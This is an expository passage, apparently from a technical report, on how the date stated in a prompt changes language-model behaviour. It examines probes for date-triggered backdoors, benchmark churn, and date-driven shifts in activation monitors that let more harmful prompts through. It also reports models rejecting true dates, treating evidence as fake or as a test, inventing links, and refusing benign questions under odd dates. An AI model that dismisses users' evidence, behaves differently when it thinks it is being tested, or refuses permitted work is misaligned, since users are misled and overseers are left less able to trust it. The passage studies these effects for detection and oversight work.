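In the largest Qwen model, a sentence in the prompt moved the associative year exactly to the target more than half the time. In two of the smaller models, the associative year matched the target more often than the declarative year did. The claim that prompts don't change the associative year therefore holds for OLMo2-1B and some other models, but not for all. Model size predicts the results poorly, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did barely better than the 4-billion one and Gemma3-27B did worse than Gemma3-12B on both measures. Exact match is a strict standard, because a model whose verbs flipped one year away from the target would count as a failure.

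A related split between stated and actual knowledge appears in commercial models. Qian and colleagues asked models to predict past financial figures, with and without an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023". For each answer, the model had to choose a value and say whether it already knew the outcome. With the instruction, the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed what GPT-5 said it knew without removing the knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, claimed to know the outcome slightly more often when given a past date.

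### Dates as tokens

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split a year into several tokens. OLMo 2 splits "2002" into "200" and "2". *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Gemma 3's tokenizer that splits "2034" into four separate digits. In both cases, going from 2026 to 2027 changes only the last token of the year, while going from 2029 to 2030 changes two. Some new years therefore change a model's input more than others simply because of how the tokenizer splits them.

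*Date Fragments* (2025) found that models reason worse about dates that their tokenizers break into more pieces, although larger models can join the pieces in their early layers. On date arithmetic questions, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was much stronger in Hausa (−0.97), for which training data is scarce, than in English (−0.17).

Bhatia and colleagues also fitted probes, which are simple formulas that estimate some property from a model's activations, in this case the year in a date. In English and Chinese, models whose activations arranged dates more neatly along a line tended to answer more questions about time correctly. These are correlations, and the probes covered only 1990 to 2024. The results do not show what happens to the line when a date is later than a model's training data.

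A model that gets a fact right for a year may still get it wrong for a day in that year. Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* with TimeStress, a set of 2,003 facts that held for a limited period. For each fact, they compared the probability a model gave the answer when the question included a right date and when it included a wrong one. For example, a model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability after a question about the US president in 2011 than after the same question about 1998. The five most robust of the 18 models got 72% to 83% of these comparisons right. But the best model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts, although the abstract that Khodja and colleagues later published gives 11%.

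Some of the errors involved dates far from the right period. The models were also inconsistent across levels of precision. When one of the five most robust models placed a fact perfectly at one level (year, month or full date), it failed to do so at another in 38% of cases. Such failures can have different sources, and *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a distorted internal representation of the date from faulty reasoning about a date the model has read correctly.

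### Other kinds of time inside a model

Models also represent several things that resemble the current date but are distinct from it, including the distance between two years. *The Other Mind* (2025) describes probes, fitted to about 500,000 pairs of years, that estimate this distance at each layer. According to the summary of this result in *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), early layers represent years as numbers, while later layers represent them more by their distance from a reference year.

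Gupta and Shenk studied duration, meaning how far into the future a task extends. They gave seven models scenarios with horizons from one day to 500 years and found a direction along which activations moved roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, so going from one day to ten days moved them about as far as going from one year to ten years. An agent planning a three-year warranty therefore has a "time" signal in its activations that does not depend on the date.

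An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, found directions in models' activations that correspond to historical period. These lead from Modern English to Old, Middle and Early Modern English, and there are similar ones for Chinese. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations while it wrote made the text sound older and often reduced mentions of later people and things, though the results varied widely between periods and models. The researchers then tried to remove writing style from the directions and keep only knowledge of the period. For the oldest period, the edited directions produced more anachronisms than the originals, which suggests that the model's representation of a period depends partly on writing style.

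### What this means for a probe

The Stanford experiments did not involve backdoors, so we can only infer what they mean for detection. The retailer's agent had the same weights on 31 December and 1 January, and with the same prompt its associative year would have been the same too. The odd calls therefore need an explanation beyond that year alone. The date in the prompt can explain them, as can the way the model compares that date with a fixed sense of the present.

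A probe could easily read the wrong year. If an agent's verb tense switches at 2025 but its system prompt gives a date in 2027, a probe for the associative year might still read 2025 while the agent schedules deliveries for 2027. If the payload depends on the date in the prompt, that probe would show nothing unusual on 1 January. A probe for the declarative year would suit this trigger better, but without a consistent pathway it has no obvious location. A probe that works on "What is the current year?" might fail when the agent is choosing a tool. The gap between the two years may also contribute when models dispute the date, though none of these studies tested that.

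The swaps show that the direction found in OLMo2-7B separates years the model treats as past from years it treats as present or future, but they do not show that it separates 2026 from 2027. The flip is at 2025, so both years fall on the later side, as does every date on which the agent is likely to run. An alarm based on this direction could therefore go off every day for a clean model, much like an alarm for any date after the cutoff.

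Numbers that are not dates could also set off the probe. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues took source activations from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" and swapped them into prompts about years. In layers 1 to 8, the number acted as a year in over 90% of the swaps. The rate was 72% at layer 16 and 35% at layer 22, and it reached zero only in the last few layers, where swaps between real years no longer worked well either. The early result is unsurprising, because a network has done little by then to distinguish between the uses of a number. But a retailer's prompts contain many four-digit numbers, and a probe in those early layers might respond to order number 2027 as if it were a year.

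A tester can guard against some of this by fitting a probe on order numbers and prices as well as dates, and writing the dates in several formats. It would also help to swap the activations the probe reads and see whether the agent's tool calls change. If they do not, the probe may have found a year the agent was not using when it opened the records.

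## How ordinary models change when only the date changes

Zahran and colleagues have made the most detailed measurement so far of how a model with no planted trigger changes with its date. They measured six open models with between 3 and 24 billion weights.

Each model answered 96 items from each of four standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, here from four subjects including anatomy and abstract algebra. GSM8K has school math problems, IFEval has writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. None of the correct answers depends on the date. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between answers under two dates came from the date.

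### Flips that cancel out

Churn is the share of test items on which a model's answer switches between correct and incorrect when one condition changes. In a made-up example, a model answers the same 100 items on two dates.

| | Correct on 10 March | Wrong on 10 March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 9 March | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong on 9 March | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The score falls from 70% to 68%, but six items have flipped. If b items out of n go from correct to wrong and c go from wrong to correct, then:

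churn = (b + c) / n = (4 + 2) / 100 = 6%

change in accuracy = (c − b) / n = (2 − 4) / 100 = −2 points

Zahran and colleagues compared nine dates from 2024 to 2026, when someone might plausibly run these models. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, a median of 6.6% of items flipped between two of these dates, and in the worst combination 23.7% did. Accuracy moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Among 100 items, six flips that each went either way at random would leave a net change of 1.9 items on average, so the observed flips show little sign of a common direction.

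For dates one day apart, the median was the 4.3% mentioned earlier. For comparison, keeping the date fixed and changing the batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together) from 32 to 8 flipped 4.2%. The table gives each model's average across the four benchmarks. Its last column covers pairs of plausible dates and counts any difference in the final answer's text.

| Model | Flips, one day apart | Flips, two plausible dates | Flips, new batch size | Answers with different text |
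|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 4.2% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 16.0% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 8.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 81% |

For SmolLM3, the three kinds of change have almost the same effect, which suggests that any small disturbance flips the same sort of item and that the particular date hardly matters. For the Llama models, moving the date by one day flips about half as many items as switching between two random dates, and the month explains much of how far a date moves their output. January dates move Llama 3.2's output about five times as far as the median date does. This may be because January is next to the December 2023 cutoff printed in the Llama template, or because it is the month farthest from the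 July baseline date. The study cannot separate these explanations. For Mistral Small and gpt-oss, the year matters more than the month.

At New Year, the retailer should probably expect results closer to the column for two plausible dates than to the column for one day. Based on the last column, a monitor that flagged every change in wording would flag most of an agent's replies to a fixed set of questions whenever the date changed.

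Some flips are simple reasoning errors. Llama 3.2 had to find which values of x make x² + 1 equal zero in a number system that contains only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. When the date was 10 February 2025, it wrote that 1² + 1 is 2, not zero, and concluded that no value works. When the date was 12 February, it wrote that 1² + 1 is 0 and answered correctly.

A second model that grades answers will also detect the difference. Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each model's answers under pairs of dates, without telling it which answer went with which date. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Where two answers written under plausible dates differed, GPT-5.4 preferred one in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. It never preferred one in 12 checks with identical answers. If the retailer used a grading model to check whether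 its agent had changed since December, the grader would often rate one version as better, even if nothing was wrong.

Averages also understate how much results can differ between two particular dates. The researchers added the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that most shifted each model's output, then compared the most different pair of dates. A median 12% of items flipped, and accuracy differed by a median 6.2 points. The largest gap was 24 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval. That model often repeats itself and never gives a final answer, and some dates make this more common. Comparing the best and worst days in a month of logs will show larger gaps than comparing two ordinary days.

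### Close calls

A new date can change a model's answer to an algebra question because two possible next tokens are often almost equally likely. Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.41 and "yes" has 0.40. If the new date moves each by 0.01 in opposite directions, greedy decoding picks "yes", and the model generates the rest of its answer to follow that word.

Batch size also affects choices between nearly tied tokens, but through rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order partly according to how many requests it processes together, and that the tiny differences can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy decoding also gave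 different outputs on different hardware, and more precise arithmetic almost removed the variation. More precision would not remove the effect of a date, because a new date changes the input.

An independent study supports the idea that the answers that change with the date are the ones that were close calls for the model. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models under every date of 2024. On multiple-choice questions where the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the same answer all year, it assigned that answer an average probability of 84%. On questions where its answer changed with the date, the average was 42%. The other eight models were also less confident on average when their answers changed, but the smallest Gemma 3 model still averaged 89% on those questions, so high confidence does not guarantee a stable answer.

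The agent may also sometimes be about equally likely to open an extra record or not. If a customer's message could refer to either of two orders, a new date might lead the agent to check both. That would explain a few unexpected lookups on ambiguous requests, but it would not easily explain them on clear ones.

The date has more chances to affect a longer answer, because one changed word early on can lead to a different argument. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 4.8 on programming and 7.8 on math problems that the models solved step by step, where the largest gap was 14.4. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason before answering multiple-choice questions increased its sensitivity to the date, although the researchers had expected a decrease. Agents usually write a lot before they act, so the results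 for longer answers are more relevant to the retailer than the multiple-choice ones.

The gap between a model's best and worst dates in a year exaggerates how much its scores usually vary. For Llama 3.1 on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation across dates was only about half a point, so scores on two ordinary days would usually differ by less than one point.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also looked for dates that were good or bad in general and found none. Accuracy did not rise or fall consistently over the year. When they compared two models on the same questions, a date moved both models in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would give. So if several unrelated models began to misbehave on the same date, the ordinary effect of the date string would be a poor explanation, and the operator would do better to look at something the models share, such as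 a tool, a service or a set of training data.

The safer reading of both studies is that the date and batch size have effects of about the same size, though the studies seem to disagree about whether the date matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that accuracy varied by 0.78% of its average across dates and by 0.61% across batch sizes, and conclude that the date has the larger effect. But they tried only eight batch sizes, on one model, and a standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter, which is enough to account for the difference.

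The date doesn't seem to have an unusually large effect, either. Rewording the system prompt in six ways changed accuracy as much as changing the date did, and changing the user location given in the prompt changed it by roughly as much. Dates elsewhere in the input can matter too. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) found that dates attached to web pages changed models' answers about those pages, even when the dates were labeled irrelevant. This is not surprising, because the questions depended on time, but an agent that reads dated order files gets many such dates every day.

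Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested one commercial model, GPT-5.1, through its API for a week in December 2025. They sent no date and let OpenAI's servers add one. The model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, varied by up to 4%, or about eight questions. They ran every test twice each day and got identical scores, so they attribute the variation to the date. This is weaker evidence than the rest because the actual date changed along with the stated date. Matching runs within a day do not rule out that the provider changed something else between days.

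### A search for damaging dates

The flips described so far mostly cancel, so Zahran and colleagues also looked for dates that would do real damage. They allowed any day from 01 to 31, any month, and any year from 0000 to 9999, which makes about 3.7 million strings, including impossible dates such as 31 February. Testing every one would have taken too long, so they searched as follows:

1. Run the model on 32 prompts with the baseline date and record the probabilities it gives to each next token.
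2. Estimate how far each of the 3.7 million dates would move those probabilities, using the network's gradient (a calculation of how small changes to the input affect the output).
3. Measure the real shift for the 512 most promising dates, move to the one with the largest shift, and repeat for 50 steps, jumping elsewhere if the search stalls.
4. Check accuracy on 32 other prompts at every tenth step, and keep the date that lowers it most.
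5. Test that date on the 96 items that played no part in the search.

They measured the shift with a quantity called the KL divergence. With P for the probabilities under the baseline date and Q for those under the new date, it is

KL = Σ P(token) × ln( P(token) / Q(token) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero if the two dates give identical probabilities. If the probabilities of two tokens go from 60/40 to 50/50, the KL divergence is 0.02, and if they go to 20/80, it is 0.38. On MMLU and IFEval, random dates from 2024 to 2026 gave Llama 3.2 an average KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.03, where the average gives more weight to the first tokens of the answer. The dates that the search found gave 0.19 to 0.69.

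Only the two Llama models had a statistically significant loss of accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. The table shows the four largest losses.

| Model | Benchmark | Date | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36 | 1 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 29 | 2 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 24 | 4 | 20.8 |
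| Llama 3.2 | MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 19 | 1 | 18.8 |

Choosing a date because it lowers accuracy could exaggerate the harm, so the last step uses fresh items. The researchers also tested the date with the largest KL divergence, regardless of its effect on accuracy, and again only the Llama models had large losses. The 36.5-point loss comes from this version of the search. Among the other four models, the biggest loss was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval. It was not significant after correction and came mostly from answers that never finished.

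These results suggest that a pattern of failures is not reliable evidence of a backdoor. Under one date, 36 items went wrong for Llama 3.1 and only one improved, although nobody had planted anything in the model. A one-sided change like this would be expected from a planted payload, whereas ordinary churn goes both ways. The damage can also be as narrow as a planted trigger. On 14 July 3846, the same model did slightly better than at baseline, and on 14 July 1342 its math score did not change. A tester who tried only 14 July in each of those years would have missed both damaging dates.

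### Refusals and the printed cutoff

The models' answers under these dates look much less like a payload. Zahran and colleagues read Llama 3.2's answers to all 41 items it got right at baseline but wrong under the dates that changed its output most on MMLU and IFEval. In 25 of them (61%), the model refused to answer, usually with a general phrase such as "I can't help with that". Six of the 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff. Another ten of the 41 were ordinary wrong answers. In the remaining six, the model objected to the date before doing the task, and the objection broke a rule, for instance by containing a comma.

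Llama 3.2 still had most of its knowledge under the 1941 date. Its MMLU score fell by 18.8 points when the researchers graded the text it wrote, but by only 5.2 points when they used the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

Both Llama templates print the December 2023 cutoff directly above the current date, so a current date in 1941 falls 82 years before the model's knowledge ends. The researchers changed only the cutoff line to test whether this contradiction was the cause.

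| Cutoff line in the prompt | MMLU loss, 25 February 1941 | IFEval loss, 28 September 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (the original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss, but moving it to 3000 keeps the contradiction and still reduces the loss by more than a third. The order of the two dates therefore explains only part of the loss, and the exact strings seem to matter too. The other four templates also print a cutoff and a date, but their models did not start refusing benchmark questions, so something in the Llama models' training probably plays a role. Each of these figures comes from only 96 items, so one item changes a figure by about one point.

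All the damaging dates fall outside 2024 to 2026, for several reasons. The simplest is that those three years make up only 0.03% of the strings in the search. Dates inside them also fit the Llama templates' cutoff of December 2023, so the prompt contains nothing odd. A separate experiment ranked all 1,096 real dates in those years by how much each changed a model's output, then tested the top six along with eight random dates. None reduced any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop was 6.2 points for the Llama models and 12.5 for gpt-oss.

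The retailer's date, 1 January 2027, is one day beyond that range. In a separate test that fixed the day at 14 July and varied the year, Llama 3.1 lost at most 5.2 points on MMLU and GSM8K in any year tested, including 2027. This makes a large drop in scores at the new year unlikely for that model but still possible, because the drops in its scores depended on the exact day.

Dates typical of a misconfigured clock affected accuracy about as much as random dates did. Under 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, accuracy changed by between −6.2 and +5.2 points.

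Dates can also affect training. Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on the same 64 examples, varying only the stated date, and compared the directions in which training first moved the weights. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.2, the cosine averaged 0.67 for random dates and was 0.19 for a date from the search. They detected no difference in the resulting models' behavior, but their checks were weak. Anyone training a clean control to compare with a suspect model should still use the same dates for both.

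### Effects on refusals and monitors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 3.2 with the date set to 26 April 2026. When rerun with the same date, all 786 worked again and produced identical responses. Under each of nine other plausible dates, between 68% and 85% still worked. More than half failed under at least one of eight randomly chosen dates, but only 2.5% failed under all eight.

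New dates do not make the model that much safer. The test used only prompts that had worked under one date, so changing the date could only turn successes into failures. In a small trial with 32 of the prompts, nine stopped working when the model processed four requests at a time instead of one, with the date unchanged. Jailbreaks often succeed narrowly, so many small changes will undo some of them.

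The same selection effect could mislead the retailer. Suppose an engineer collects the requests that led to odd calls on 1 January and runs them again with a December date. Some of the odd calls will disappear even if the agent has no trigger, because the engineer chose only requests that went wrong under one particular prompt. A fairer test would also include requests that went well on 1 January and count how many of those go wrong with the December date.

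Refusals of harmless requests were much more stable. On 100 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, no plausible date changed any model's refusal rate by a statistically significant amount. For the four models that do not write out long reasoning first, 97% to 100% of the safe prompts they answered at baseline also got an answer under every plausible date. SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, which do reason first, were less consistent, with 10% to 14% of outcomes differing between plausible dates. But shuffling the order of the prompts at a fixed date changed 8% to 9% of outcomes, and most of the differences for gpt-oss were in whether it finished an answer. Dates far outside the plausible range did raise refusals. Under dates in 1941 and 1963, Llama 3.2's refusal rate on the safe prompts rose from 6% to about 20%, and Mistral Small's roughly doubled from 12%.

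The last safety test was of the activation monitors mentioned earlier, which are probes with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers fitted the probes to each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 using prompts dated 26 April 2026, then changed the date in 2,556 other prompts without adjusting the thresholds. These are the average results for the simpler of two kinds of probe, in the deeper half of the network.

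| Stated date | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 (used in training) | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Nine ordinary plausible dates | 0.8–1.3% | 1.4–2.6% |
| Eight plausible dates that move the model most | 0.55–0.60% | 3.7–4.4% |
| 28 September 1963 | 11.6% | 0.5% |

On most plausible dates, the monitor works about as well as it did in training. On the eight dates that move Llama 3.2 most, which fall in mid-December and mid-January, it flags fewer harmless and harmful prompts, as if its threshold had been raised. With 50,000 harmless requests a day, the retailer would see about 300 false alarms instead of 500 and would have no obvious reason to suspect that the monitor was also missing more harmful requests. An operator who expects trouble at new year to cause more alarms could see fewer instead. A date in 1963 has the opposite effect and would produce about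 5,800 false alarms a day.

The average probe missed about 8 of the 346 plainly harmful prompts with the training date and 13 to 15 on the worst plausible dates, so the rise is real but small in absolute terms. The monitors still caught nearly all the jailbreaks, missing at most 0.3% at any date. The eight dates cluster in two parts of the calendar, so they are closer to two observations than eight. The researchers also chose to report the deeper layers after seeing where the big changes were.

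### How far the results reach

None of this work tested an agent that calls tools, although such agents get the date from the same templates. Zahran and colleagues studied only open models of up to 24 billion parameters, in English and with greedy decoding, and they changed only the date and the cutoff line in the system prompt. Many deployed models are larger and choose tokens partly at random.

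Their samples are also small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula gives error bars that are too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. The date study has 96 per benchmark. Its main comparisons avoid this problem by using an exact test on the number of items that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but with so few items, such a test can easily miss a loss of a few points. The finding of "no significant loss at any plausible date" therefore does not rule out small losses.

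Comparing these results with other published ones is difficult because hardly anyone records the date. Zahran and colleagues found eleven evaluation tools that do not fix the date, and four of these keep a copy of the finished prompt, mostly in optional logs or temporary storage. They also read 16 conference papers that reported experiments on models whose templates insert the current date. Thirteen gave the type of processor and ten gave the decoding settings, but none gave the date. The released code for three of the papers contained a fixed date that the paper did not mention.

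Both research teams recommend fixing the date during tests and reporting it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would prefer to remove it from the template where possible. A retailer whose agent schedules deliveries can't remove the date, but it can save the finished prompt with every tool call.

### The "winter break" of December 2023

In late 2023, long before these studies, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. A popular theory held that it worked less hard in December, and some suggested it had learned from its training text that people slow down before the holidays. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, OpenAI said the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix.

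The developer Rob Lynch tested the theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task repeatedly through the API, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. In the post that Willison quoted, Lynch reported 477 completions for each month, with a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference between two averages at least this large, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

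Lynch's post gives no unit for the lengths, but a later summary, the Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, gives them in characters. That must be right, because GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in a reply, and the May average is higher than that. The difference is 212 characters, or about 5%, which is perhaps three lines of code. The p-value implies a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters. Few users would notice the difference, since if the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December answer only about 59% of the time.

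Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a bell curve. Van der Watt (2023) reported in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo ran a test better suited to such data and found no significant difference. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* says that Arawjo could not reproduce the result, which suggests that he tested a new set of completions.

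The objection about the bell curve is weak for a sample this large. A t-test compares averages, and averages of several hundred values roughly follow a bell curve even when the values themselves do not. Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, simulated heavily skewed data with equal averages. With 500 values in each group, the t-test wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. Fagerland's simulations did not include extreme outliers, but skewed lengths alone would not produce a p-value as small as Lynch's.

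The usual replacement, a rank test, also tests a different question: whether a random value from one group tends to be lower than a random value from the other. In one of Fagerland's simulations with 1,000 values per group, two groups had the same mean and median but differed by 10% in spread, and a rank test detected a difference 99% of the time. Such tests are more sensitive with large samples, so a rank test on Lynch's own data would probably have detected a difference.

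A small sample is a better explanation for the failed replication. The Ximalaya summary describes an attempt, possibly Arawjo's, with only 80 completions per month and a p-value of about 0.089. Even if Lynch's figures were exactly right, a test of that size would reach the usual 0.05 threshold only a little over half the time, so the failure is very weak evidence either way.

The larger problem is that Lynch's result, even if it were correct, comes from a single task and two months. Zahran and colleagues found that almost any two dates change what a model writes, so a difference between May and December could be an accident of those two prompts. Showing a holiday effect would require a pattern across all twelve months and many tasks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no such pattern over 2024, though they measured accuracy, not length, and did not test GPT-4 Turbo.

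Lynch's test also could not explain most of the complaints. It changed only the stated date, whereas users had seen ChatGPT change over several weeks, during which OpenAI could have altered many other things. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive announced an improvement in February 2024. December was over by then, so even a real recovery would not have shown whether the season or a repair was responsible.

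## When models refuse to believe the date

A model may also treat the true date as false. This disbelief depends on the calendar, as a planted trigger does, but it can arise without anyone planting it. It can also affect how an agent handles real customers. Most public reports concern Gemini, Google's family of models.

### What users reported

The day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the date was 17 November 2025. He wrote that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, but the model called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed giveaways in the images. He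 then noticed that its search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

These observations come from one person's account of one conversation, and the explanations came from commentators. BusinessGhana attributed the stubbornness to training on human-written text. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* took the episode as a sign that models rely entirely on training data and connected tools. The missing tool can't be the whole explanation, because Karpathy had already given Gemini search results by hand. Gemini may give more weight to its own tool than to a user's uploads, which are easier to fake, but we can't tell from a single conversation.

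An earlier version, Gemini 2.5, behaved in much the same way. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user posted some of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. When the user gave the date as 3 April 2025, the reasoning listed four explanations, none of which was that the user was right: a typo, a sincere mistake, a test of the model's knowledge of the date, and a wrong clock on the user's computer. Another user in the thread described troubleshooting sessions in which the model kept blaming a wrong date in the computer system, which sent people looking for a fault that wasn't there. In a second thread, *Time craziness from the past*, a user gave Gemini 2.5 a link to a website showing the current date. The model reported that it had opened the page and that the date there was May 2024.

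By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro usually answered questions about current events correctly, but one user published summaries of its reasoning that still treated the news as invented. In one summary, the model treated search results dated 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. In another, it concluded that the results were almost certainly simulated and that it was probably being tested. It counted the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

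Some reports link the disbelief to misbehavior on weaker evidence. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool found that the agent had made up links to support claims on a website, and the agent then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. But models also make up links when no date is in dispute, and an explanation given afterwards may not identify the real cause.

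Google's documentation suggests that the problem is real. For Gemini 3 Flash, *Prompt design strategies* recommends adding "Remember it is 2026 this year" to the system instructions, along with a sentence giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

### A test with 800 documents

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigates why removing bad examples from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often fails to remove a bad behavior. One of the behaviors it measures is date confusion. The researchers gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a grading model checked each response and its reasoning for skepticism that the year was really 2026. The score is the share of responses in which the grader found any.

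Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion after fine-tuning on Google's data, while the open model Olmo 3 did not after fine-tuning on its own data. To find the source of the difference, the researchers started with Gemini 3 Flash before post-training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data. They kept the prompts the same and varied which model had written the responses.

Date confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Olmo's data, where two other companies' models had written them. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also had a different effect from Gemini's, as Olmo's did. The post gives exact rates only in charts, but its text says that each trained model's rate tended to follow that of the model that wrote the responses it was trained on, and was always lower. Because only the responses changed, this is good evidence that they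 cause most of the confusion.

When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then looked at the 734 prompts where either response mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 prompts with dates | Responses to the other 9,266 | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
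| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |

Replacing 7% of the responses removed the behavior, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect. The replacements show the model another way to respond to dates. When the examples are only deleted, the model seems to generalize from the rest of Gemini's responses. The researchers could not tell whether it does so because the remaining examples contain milder doubts or because they suggest the kind of assistant that would doubt the date.

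Someone investigating the retailer's agent could mistake this for poisoning, because a small set of examples that mention dates determines how the model reacts to a new year, and filtering them out does not help. But the responses were another model's ordinary output, and nobody had written them to produce doubt. Finding such examples in the training data would not be enough to show that someone had planted a trigger.

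Later stages of training may matter less, at least for Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning, and finds similar results on a range of safety tests. Other models also doubt the date. In the comments on Google DeepMind's filter study, a reader described a quick check in which two of Google's open Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

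The 800-prompt test has two limits. All its documents carry 2026 dates, so the score does not show how doubt grows as dates get later. The score also counts expressions of doubt, but a model can express doubt and still write a good summary.

### From a late date to a different action

Date disbelief could change what an agent does in four steps:

1. The prompt contains a date later than the model's default year.
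2. The model's reasoning treats the date as false.
3. The reasoning concludes that someone invented the scenario or is testing the model.
4. The model acts on that conclusion.

The conflict between the dates is well established. Models have a default year, and van Adrichem and colleagues found two separate internal notions of it. The conflict is larger when a model's training data is older at the time people use it. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates* (2026) lists the cutoffs for models released in spring 2026, which can be used to calculate the gaps.

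| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | about 16 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 20 April 2026 | about 12 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | about 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | about 4 months |

Gemini's long gap may help explain why so many of the reports are about it. The true date may seem even further away to a model that places its own cutoff too early. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed its cutoff 19 months too early.

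A gap between a model's training data and the current date does not always make the model doubt the date. Google DeepMind's experiments started from the same pretrained Gemini 3 Flash each time, but the model doubted that the year was 2026 after training on some responses and not on others. How a model is trained to respond to an unexpected date matters at least as much as how unexpected the date is.

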